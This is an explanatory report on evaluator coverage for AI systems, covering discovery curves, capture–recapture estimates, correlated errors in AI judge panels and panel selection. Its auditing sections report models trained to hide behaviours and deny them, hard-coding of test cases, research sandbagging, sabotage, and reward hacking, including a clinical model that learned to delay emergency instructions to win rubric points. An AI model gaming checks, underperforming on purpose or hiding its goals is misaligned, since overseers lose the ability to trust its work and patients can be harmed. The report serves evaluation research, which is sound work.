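Assigning someone to the pairs of failures that straddle two fields, even someone who knows both fields, helps only if that person sees the right evidence. When two conditions jointly trigger a failure, they have to see both conditions together. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of food. Asking how to serve the dish is harmless if the food is fresh and dangerous if it has spoiled, while asking for a description is harmless either way.

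Only one of these four combinations is unsafe. A reviewer who sees only the photographs can tell which food has spoiled but not which request goes with it, so they can pick out the unsafe case at most half of the time. A reviewer who sees only the requests faces the same limit.

An evaluator who sees both conditions can still misjudge what the system should do. In 8.3% of the apparent joint failures that Duan and colleagues examined, the two changes together altered the correct answer, though neither did alone. An evaluator who checked each change separately and assumed that the two together also left the correct answer unchanged could report a correct response as a failure.

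Looking for dangerous combinations can cause false alarms too. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes an AI checker for sets of individually harmless images. The checker sometimes treated innocent objects as signs of illegal trade or hidden explosives. It also missed dangerous combinations, such as when it mistook pills beside a digital scale for confectionery packaging.

To trace how a failure spreads, an evaluator needs the record of the whole run and some independent evidence, such as the web page an agent says it read. Claude's annotations suggest that a separate judge who read the evidence the agents had not used could have found the fault in 74% of the 95 failed runs. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with such a judge, so the figure estimates how often the judge would have had the necessary evidence, which a real judge might still have overlooked.

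To uncover masking, an evaluator has to retest after each repair and include cases that passed before. In the teaspoon example, the final dose was correct until someone repaired the translation. An evaluator who repeated only the failed cases would miss that the new answer gives the patient too little.

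## How many evaluators are enough?

No single evaluator finds everything, so organisations add more until the extra findings stop being worth the cost. How soon that happens depends on how hard the failures are to find. If each evaluator independently has a 60% chance of finding a failure, at least one of three will find it 94% of the time. If the chance is 5%, a panel of twenty will miss it more than a third of the time. Adding evaluators doesn't help if none of them can recognise the failure.

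### The discovery curve

Suppose that every evaluator finds every failure with the same probability *p*, and that they work independently. One evaluator misses a given failure with probability 1 − *p*, two both miss it with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under the union rule, which counts a failure as found if any member of the panel reports it, the panel therefore finds an average share of

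*D* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Each new evaluator finds a share *p* of the failures that earlier evaluators missed. In a system with *N* failures, evaluator number *n* + 1 adds an average of *Np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ new ones, a number that shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted this curve to 11 studies, some with user tests and others with evaluators inspecting a design. The average *p* was 0.31. At that value, three people find 67% of the problems and five find 84%.

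Nielsen and Molich based the familiar advice to use three to five evaluators on their four experiments from 1990. They drew thousands of random groups from the participants and merged the reports in each group. Coverage rose steeply up to about five evaluators and levelled off at about ten. Nielsen and Molich advised spending any remaining money on other evaluation methods, so they did not present five evaluators as a complete test.

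It also pays to keep adding evaluators beyond the number that gives the best value for money. For a medium-large software project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that four evaluators would give the highest ratio of benefits to costs, but that each added evaluator up to the sixteenth would still be worth paying for. With the averages from their studies (41 problems and a *p* of 0.31), the sixteenth evaluator would find a new problem only about once in 20 projects. Paying for that evaluator makes sense when a missed problem costs far more than an evaluator, which is likely for a medical AI assistant.

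The advice also assumes a *p* near the average. Across the studies, *p* ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, so five evaluators would find between 47% and 99% of the problems. Part of that range comes from differences in the evaluators' expertise. For the telephone banking dialogue, *p* was 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for the double experts. According to the curve, finding 80% of the problems would take seven non-specialists, four specialists or two double experts.

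Finding rare problems takes many more test users. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that the often-quoted claim that five users find 85% of problems applies only to problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks tested. If a problem affects 1% of users, a test with five users has a 5% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 85% would take 189 users.

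### When some failures are harder to find

The curve is badly wrong when some failures are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 failures, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding any given easy failure and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one, so the average *p* is 0.325.

| Evaluators | Failures found, predicted from the average | Failures actually found | Easy ones found | Hard ones found |
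|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 54.4 | 46.9 | 42.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 60.8 | 49.5 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 98.0 | 70.1 | 50.0 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 100.0 | 82.1 | 50.0 | 32.1 |

Five evaluators find 61% of the failures, not the 86% predicted from the average, and nearly all of the 39 they miss are hard. Reaching 86% would take 25 evaluators. The average overstates coverage because it counts repeat detections, such as the fourth and fifth reports of an easy failure. Differences between evaluators don't cause the same error, because even if some people are better than others at finding every kind of failure, panels drawn at random still follow the curve on average.

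The curve also underestimates how many new failures later evaluators will find. In this example, it predicts 0.09 for the sixteenth evaluator, when the true average is 1.2. A manager who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the work was almost finished and that another evaluator would be a waste of money.

Nielsen and Molich's experiments show a similar gap. If *p* is the share of problems that the average evaluator found in each of the four designs, the curve predicts that five evaluators would find 97%, 91%, 78% and 67% of the problems, an average of 83%. After merging the actual reports, Nielsen and Molich estimated that five evaluators generally find about two thirds.

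Law and Hvannberg (2004), in *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, tested a website for exchanging teaching materials with 17 users in four countries. Of the 88 problems they recorded, 41 were found by only one user each, and none was found by more than nine. If all the problems had been equally easy to find, only about 25 would have been found by exactly one user. Because so many were found only once, the website probably had other problems that no user found.

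A small team can't see this in its own results. On average, each of the three users of the English version revealed 40% of the problems on their combined list. If 40% were the true *p*, three users would reveal 78% of all the problems. They revealed 21 of the 88 known problems, or 24%, and the 88 were probably incomplete.

### Estimating what everyone missed

A team can estimate the total number of failures from how often its evaluators find the same ones. This method, capture–recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

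With evaluators, suppose one finds *a* failures, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists. The second evaluator has found a share *m*/*a* of the first one's failures. If that is also their share of all the failures, the total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*.

Nielsen and Landauer derived their estimate for two evaluators from the discovery curve. The estimate is the same formula applied to two lists of average length.

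In the example with 100 failures, each evaluator finds 32.5 on average. They share 18 easy failures and almost no hard ones, so the estimated total is 32.5² / 18.1, or about 58. Together they find 47 different failures, so they would conclude that they had found 80% of the total when they had found less than half. Hard failures add almost nothing to the overlap, so the estimate mostly reflects the easy ones.

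The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the second evaluator has a 60% chance of finding the failures that the first finds hard, and a 5% chance of finding the others. Each still finds 32.5, but they share only three, and the estimate rises to 352. Together they find 62 failures, more than the first pair did. A small overlap can therefore mean that many failures remain or that the evaluators have different strengths, and the two lists alone can't show which.

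False alarms also raise the estimate. Nielsen and Molich found that usually only one evaluator reports any given false alarm, so false alarms lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. If each of the two similar evaluators also reported ten false alarms, and nobody removed them, the estimate would rise from 58 to 100, which is correct only because two errors cancel out. Failing to notice that two reports describe the same failure also raises the estimate.

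The estimate varies less with more evaluators. Across Nielsen and Landauer's datasets, its standard deviation fell from 21% of the observed total with four evaluators to 9% with six. But a stable estimate can still be much too low if it leaves out the hard failures.

### Corrections and what they need

Law and Hvannberg lowered *p* with a correction that averages two adjustments, one for the small number of users and one, called Good–Turing, for the share of problems that only one user revealed. For their 17 users, it reduced *p* from 0.14 to 0.09, which raises the curve's estimate of the users needed for 80% coverage from 11 to 18. The correction requires only the number of users who found each problem, but it still treats all problems as equally hard to find.

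Other corrections allow difficulty to vary. One that ecologists use to count species, devised by the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of missed failures as

((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *f*₁ is the number that exactly one evaluator found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. Law and Hvannberg's counts were 41 and 21, which gives about 38 missed problems and a total of 126. The formula tends to underestimate, so their 17 users probably revealed no more than 70% of the problems.

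In the example with 100 failures, Chao's formula estimates a total of about 58 with two evaluators, 67 with five and 97 with ten. It works only once a few hard failures have been found twice. Even with ten evaluators, the estimate relies on about four failures that exactly two people found, so a little luck could change it considerably.

A team that knows which kinds of failure are hard to find can also estimate the number of each kind separately. In the example, two evaluators each find 30 easy failures and share 18, which gives the correct total of 50. But only about one pair of evaluators in eight would share a hard failure, so most pairs would have no overlap from which to estimate the number of hard failures.

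All of these methods need a record of who found what, with duplicates merged and false alarms removed. They cannot count failures that no evaluator could find, because those failures never appear in the record.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

AI agents make it much cheaper to repeat an evaluation many times. In July 2025, Anthropic described three agents that help with alignment audits, which look for hidden or harmful tendencies in a model. One, the investigator, could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic had previously asked teams of people to uncover a goal that a model had learned to conceal, and it tested the investigator on the same task.

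*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a summary for a reading group, describes a model with 53 biases, such as always preferring recipes with chocolate. An auditing agent had to trace the biases to their cause, synthetic documents in the training data. Each run took three to eight hours. A single agent succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. A "super-agent" that started from the reports of ten runs succeeded 42% of the time.

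If the ten runs were independent, the chance that at least one found the answer was 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The super-agent's 42% is about what four independent runs would give if someone could always recognise a correct report.

Differences in difficulty can't explain this gap, since there was only one goal to find. The runs also used the same agent on the same model, so one run's failure should not have affected another's chances. Most likely, the super-agent often had the right answer among its reports and did not choose it. On average, only 1.3 of the ten reports would have been correct, and it had to pick them out from the rest. Nielsen and Molich could assume that people would recognise a usability problem once someone pointed it out, but a claim about a model's hidden goal is much harder to check.

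Both success rates may be too high for new tasks, because Anthropic also used this one to develop the agent.

### Behaviours that repeated runs missed

Anthropic's second agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. Across ten behaviours, 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. If every behaviour had that success rate, two runs would produce a working test about 99% of the time. But the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. Boyer names three:

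- self-promotion
- hard-coding test cases, which means writing code that returns the answers its tests expect without solving the problem
- research sandbagging, which means deliberately doing research tasks badly

If all the failures were on these three, the agent succeeded in 60% of its runs on them and in every run on the other seven.

The third agent looks for problems without knowing what they are. It made two attempts with each of 255 starting instructions and found seven of the ten behaviours, though people had to review the most suspicious conversations. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that this agent struggled with the same behaviours as the test-building agent.

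Boyer also describes an experiment in which an investigator had 50 runs on each behaviour and still failed to identify hard-coded tests and research sandbagging. With a 13% chance of success per run, it would fail all 50 runs only about once in 1,000 attempts, so its real chance on these behaviours was probably much lower.

The agents' choice of prompts is part of the explanation. According to Boyer, their coding problems were not very hard. A model that hard-codes answers only when it can't solve a problem will behave normally on easy ones, so an agent could run hundreds of easy tests and see nothing wrong. A few much harder problems would probably reveal more than another 50 runs.

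These results may also overstate the agents' ability. Anthropic created the ten behaviours by writing them into the models' instructions, and the red-teaming agent sometimes used those instructions to uncover the behaviours. Boyer notes that the investigator did not discover subtle behaviours such as blackmail in Anthropic's production models.

### More runs or different tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a newer agent on 56 models in *AuditBench*. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it, using four combinations of training methods for each behaviour. The agent, built on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, investigated each model 16 times, with up to ten guesses each time. Using ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second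 AI model to write many varied texts, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format. These rates aren't comparable with the 13% from 2025, because the task was different and the agent had up to ten guesses.

With a success rate of 35.5% per run, the discovery curve predicts that 16 runs would uncover 99.9% of the behaviours. But the agent's success varied widely by behaviour. It identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Sheshadri and colleagues note that some other behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country, often did not appear at all in ordinary conversation.

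Changing the tool sometimes helped far more than adding runs. With conversation alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With either of two additional tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Conversation alone would take 43 runs to have the same chance of at least one success as a single run with either tool, and someone would then have to find the right answer among as many as 430 guesses.

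A tool that lowers an agent's average success rate can still help it find particular behaviours. When the agent could read the results of Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It identified the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, but it identified the habit of agreeing with users in 41, more than twice as many as without Petri. A team that had already run the basic agent several times could therefore gain more from one run with Petri than from another run of the basic agent.

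Current methods do better when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate with much precision how often such an audit would fail.

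The hardest models in *AuditBench* learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained not to confess to it, using the stronger of two kinds of training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and none of the 12 additional tools beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

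## Do panels of AI judges add coverage?

AI judges are cheap, so an organisation that doubts one judge's verdicts can easily add more. Running the same model again helps little, because it mostly misses the same failures. Many teams therefore combine models from different developers and use the majority verdict.

The argument for using panels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose the members of a jury choose between two verdicts by majority, vote independently, and each have the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, a jury of three is right 78% of the time and a jury of nine 90%. If the chance is below one half, a larger jury is less likely to be right. When each member is right 40% of the time, a jury of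 nine is right only 27% of the time.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large AI judge with several smaller ones from different developers. Kohli reports in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that these panels outperformed single large judges on six datasets. If models from different developers make different mistakes, a majority vote should correct most of them.

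### Nine judges and about two votes

To find out how different the models' mistakes are, Kohli gave nine models from seven families the same questions, 1,000 from each of three datasets. Two of the datasets asked how two sentences are related. If the first is "A man is asleep on a train", then "The man is driving the train" contradicts it, while "The man is going home" may or may not be true. The third dataset asked which of two hypotheses was more plausible. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

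Kohli then measured how often the judges were wrong on the same questions. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors coincide only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same questions. On the first dataset, MNLI, the average over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of votes:

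*n*eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation. For nine judges, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, so *n*eff = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. The nine judges together carry about as much information as two judges whose errors are unrelated.

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. Five of Kohli's judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and a hundred judges with the same average correlation would provide only 2.52. As *k* grows, *n*eff approaches 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

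The table compares the panel's accuracy with its best member's and with a simulation's. In the simulation, each judge makes its usual kinds of error on easy and hard questions, but independently of the others. The last row comes from RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
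|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of what independent judges would have achieved, and it never clearly beat its best member.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The panel was still wrong less often when it was unanimous than when it was divided, where its error rate was 36.9%. But a person who reviewed only the divided votes would have missed all 29 unanimous mistakes.

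### Why different developers and better voting rules didn't help

Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same developer (about 0.44) than between judges from different developers (0.39). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

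Judges' errors will correlate somewhat whenever questions differ in difficulty, but difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation here. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06. This test may not account for questions that are easy for people but hard for every model. The judges also shared at least one tendency, choosing "contradiction" too often. On the questions that all nine got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although it was the correct answer to only 16.5% of questions overall.

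Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.456 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes. One weights judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Another, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority (70.7% against 72.0%). Its reliability estimates depend partly on which judges agree with each other, so judges that share mistakes can look reliable. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

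The study covers only one set of nine models, some of them now old, and only tasks with two or three possible answers. Many of the MNLI questions also lack a clear answer. At least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on those 179 questions and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct choices don't come from a vote.

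Kohli estimates that ten human answers would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favours people because it counts the most common human answer as correct, so a mistake that most people make never counts as a human error.

The little evidence on open-ended tasks points the same way. *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries*, a news article about a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues, reports that several AI judges working together did no better than the best single judge.

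### The best judge and the average judge

These results are compatible with the 2024 proposal because, as Kohli explains, the earlier paper compared its panels with the average individual judge. Both findings hold in Kohli's own data. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, the panel 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%. Using the panel therefore gains a team 4.5 points on average over picking a judge at random, but only 0.2 points over using the best judge, if the team already knows which one that is.

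Identifying the best judge takes a set of examples with known answers, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B led on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A panel is therefore a reasonable way for a team without such examples to guard against picking a weak judge. However, the weaker members sometimes outvote the strongest when it alone is right. On MNLI, removing a judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

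Small AI judges are much cheaper than large ones, but their verdicts sometimes differ. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) had five small models and five large ones grade the same work by AI agents. The small panel cost about 5% as much as the large one, and their majority verdicts matched on an average of 84% of the criteria. The small panel split three to two on roughly 30% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large panel. The comparison measures agreement between the panels, so it can't show which was right.

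More splits suggest that the small judges' votes are less correlated. But the effective number of votes is useful only alongside the judges' accuracy, because judges that guess at random are also perfectly independent.

### Majority rule and union rule

A panel that looks for failures can use the union rule instead of voting. One member's report is then enough, so the panel can catch a failure that only one member sees. At least one of Kohli's nine judges gave the right answer on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, while the majority was right on 720. To get the other 229 right, someone would have had to know which judge to believe.

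Suppose a hospital uses three AI judges to look for mistranslations. Two are general models that each catch 20% of them, and the third is a specialist that catches 90%. Each judge also flags 5% of correct translations. The table shows the results if all three work independently, and if the two general models always give the same verdict.

| Rule and outcome | All three independent | General models always agree |
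|---|---|---|
| Majority: mistranslations caught | 33% | 20% |
| Union: mistranslations caught | 94% | 92% |
| Majority: sound answers flagged | 0.7% | 5% |
| Union: sound answers flagged | 14% | 10% |

Under the majority rule, the two weaker judges cancel most of the specialist's contribution by outvoting it. If they always agree, the specialist's vote never changes the result. Correlation also lowers detection under the union rule, but by only two points, because the specialist's report counts however the others vote.

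The union rule creates a lot of extra checking when failures are rare. If 10 answers in 1,000 contain a mistranslation, the independent panel catches about nine of them but also flags about 141 sound answers, so someone has to check about 150 reports to confirm nine failures.

The hospital can't use the effective number of votes to work out how much a union will miss. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a result that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three judges each miss half of the failures, with no correlation between any two of them. All three might miss the same quarter of the failures, or there might be no failure that all three miss. The formula gives three effective votes in both cases.

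### When two judges flag different conversations

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter with real judges. The Microsoft team tested chatbots for deception in six-turn conversations with a simulated user. A judge checked each conversation against ten criteria, such as whether the chatbot had fabricated evidence, and a conversation passed only if it met every criterion that applied.

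A GPT-5.5 judge passed 82% of 120 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a judge using Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 80%. But the judges mostly disagreed about which conversations failed. At least one judge flagged 36 conversations, and both flagged only 10 of them. The pass rate is therefore about 70% if one flag is enough to fail a conversation, and about 92% if both judges must flag it.

Of the two judges, Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions to a user who kept pressing, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual lapses. A panel of both might therefore cover more real failures than either alone. But without an independent check of the 26 disputed conversations, nobody can tell how many are failures rather than false alarms.

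The choice of judge also changed which chatbot looked best. Each entry below is the share of conversations that passed.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 as chatbot | Opus 4.7 as chatbot | Grok 4.3 as chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

Opus 4.7's pass rate varied by 35 points depending on the judge. When the team kept the same judge and generated new conversations with GPT-5.5, the pass rate only varied between 82% and 87%. The ranking also depends on which judges' scores are averaged. Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by one point with all three judges, but trails it by half a point without Grok 4.3.

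Fogliato and colleagues also found that the criterion a chatbot failed most often depended more on the judge than on the chatbot. A developer who uses one judge to decide what to fix could therefore spend months on problems that other judges might not rank first.

### What AI judges miss together

Evaluators have shared misses when they overlook the same failures more often than they would by chance. For example, as described earlier, eight designs of AI judge could barely tell a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. Fox and colleagues also tried voting, new wording and automatic improvement of the judge's instructions. These changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but the judges still didn't flag notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. With such judges, even the union rule adds false alarms about as fast as it adds detections.

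Fox and colleagues think judges miss omissions because they are asked whether anything is missing, and an omission leaves no text to examine. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the consultation and then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another version, which did both steps in a single request, caught 37% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Both versions failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else, for example when the diagnosis referred to an examination finding that the examination section no longer recorded.

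Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Adding a physician to a panel of AI judges would therefore probably help it catch omissions more than adding another AI judge would.

AI judges can also be far too lenient about safety. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Gershon and colleagues used AI judges to assess answers from a system that helps doctors treat children. The judges' ratings on a safety scale agreed with physicians', but when the judges had to pass or fail each answer, they passed between 89% and 100% of those the physicians considered unsafe. Panels of models agreed with the physicians no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

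At detection rates this low, a panel would miss most unsafe answers even if its judges were fully independent. If three judges each caught 11% of the unsafe answers, the best rate in that range, the union rule would catch 30% and the majority rule 3%. If the judges tended to miss the same answers, the union rule would catch less than 30%.

A team that chooses judges for their agreement with experts can overlook this kind of bias. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts and an AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored answers to 413 management problems. The judge's rankings matched those of individual experts better than the experts' rankings matched each other's. But the judge exaggerated the differences between systems. On a five-point scale, it gave the best system 4.54 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04.

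AI judges sometimes find errors that people miss. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes one that caught subtle errors human reviewers had overlooked in medical answers, such as the inclusion of drugs that don't treat asthma. Adding one AI judge to a panel of people can therefore increase coverage, even if a fifth AI judge adds very little.

### Judging research proposals

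On some tasks, AI judges fail Condorcet's basic requirement that each panel member do better than chance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Across 92 pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did narrowly better than chance, and the others scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Human researchers would have scored an estimated 77%.

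Each proposal responded to a research question, and the models all focused on how well it answered that question, despite instructions not to. This bias mattered most when both proposals responded to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. A panel of judges that shared this bias would choose the wrong proposal more consistently than any one of them. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

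The answer key is uncertain. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept a preference only if the researcher held it with strong confidence after a discussion and had given the two proposals scores that differed by at least two points out of five. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for their first ratings of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal.

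A low score on this test also doesn't mean that a model lacks research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments when they can see the results and try again. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with less than half the experimental compute, although the uncertainty was large (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model that judges a proposal before anyone has run an experiment has no results to learn from.

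### Optimising a system against the panel

Developers use judges' scores to measure a system, but also to choose between answers, select a prompt or train a model. These other uses favour whatever the judges wrongly reward. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple case, in which a model writes *K* answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score from the panel.

They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Part of the error belongs to that judge alone, and part is common to the whole panel. Averaging over more judges shrinks the first part but leaves the second untouched. If *v* is the variance of the panel's average error, and the errors follow a bell curve or are less prone to extremes, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most

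√(2*v* ln *K*)

on average, leaving aside any error that affects all answers to the question equally. The limit grows slowly with *K*, but it never stops growing.

Kohli's figures come from a different kind of task, but they give a sense of scale. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, then *v* = 1/*n*eff. For one judge choosing among ten answers, the limit is 2.15. A panel with 2.18 effective votes lowers it to 1.45, but the limit returns to 2.15 once the developer searches about 150 answers. With nine fully independent judges, the developer would have to search a billion answers to reach 2.15.

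An error that all the judges share can't be detected from the panel's scores alone. Suppose every judge gives long answers two extra points. The judges would agree, and their scores would be the same as if long answers were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding such an error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. A single stronger AI judge isn't enough, because its random errors look just like an error that the whole panel shares. They suggest using two outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact automated check and a judge that isn't on the panel.

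Panels still offer some protection. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments with reward models, the AI models that score answers during training. Combining several reward models often reduced this kind of exploitation, especially when the models differed before they were trained to score, but the errors they all shared remained exploitable.

Two clinical studies show what exploitation can look like. In Abou Mrad and colleagues' study, a model trained on the total of several rubric items learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers scored as less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. In the other study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family.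 The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

Current models differ widely in how often they reward hack, or pass a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Several other developers' models had rates above 10%. These rates are for agents carrying out tasks. A model that rarely cheats on purpose can still drift towards its judges' preferences when developers keep selecting the answers that score best.

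Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend using cases that played no part in development to test any change prompted by a judge. The assessors should not know which version they are reading or how the judge rated it. The cases stop working as a test once developers use the results to decide what to change next, because the developers are then optimising against the cases as well as the judge.

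## How should a panel be chosen and organised?

The nine AI judges that Kohli tested provided only about as much information as two independent votes, so a candidate's own score is a poor guide to what they would add to a panel. An organisation that can afford three evaluators needs people or models who find different failures. It also has to decide whether they all review everything, whether they confer, and what to tell and show them.

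### Adding whoever finds most of what is left

An evaluator's marginal coverage is the share of failures, weighted by severity, that they would find and the existing panel would miss. Under the union rule, and if misses are independent, the probability that the whole panel misses a failure mode is the product of its members' probabilities of missing it. If *q*₁ to *q*₄ are these products for four failure modes and *w*₁ to *w*₄ are the severity weights, a new evaluator with detection probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄ has a marginal coverage of

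*w*₁*p*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂*q*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃*q*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄*q*₄.

The greedy method starts with the evaluator who has the highest coverage alone, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest marginal coverage. The table applies it to the invented hospital, whose medical assistant has four equally serious failure modes: plain dose errors, missing emergency instructions, mistranslations, and dose errors caused by a mistranslated unit.

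| Candidate | Coverage alone | Added to the bilingual clinician | Added to the clinician and the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual clinician | 0.525 | – | – |
| Pharmacist | 0.350 | 0.193 | – |
| Translator | 0.375 | 0.160 | 0.133 |
| General physician | 0.325 | 0.173 | 0.077 |

The bilingual clinician is chosen first, with a coverage of 0.525. Adding the pharmacist raises coverage to 0.72, and adding the translator raises it to 0.85. A hospital that ranked candidates by their individual coverage would have chosen the translator second, which would have raised coverage to only 0.685 because the clinician already catches 60% of mistranslations. The pharmacist and the general physician together cover 0.505, less than the bilingual clinician alone, because neither can read the translated answers.

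The greedy method doesn't always find the best panel, but the panel it chooses covers at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best panel of the same size would cover. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of how AI models write grading rubrics, cites this standard guarantee, which dates from 1978.

The proof compares the current panel with the best panel of *k* members. Adding all *k* of those members to the current panel would close the gap in coverage, so at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of it alone. The greedy method picks someone who adds at least as much. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/*e*. For a panel of three, the greedy method guarantees about 70% of the best panel's coverage.

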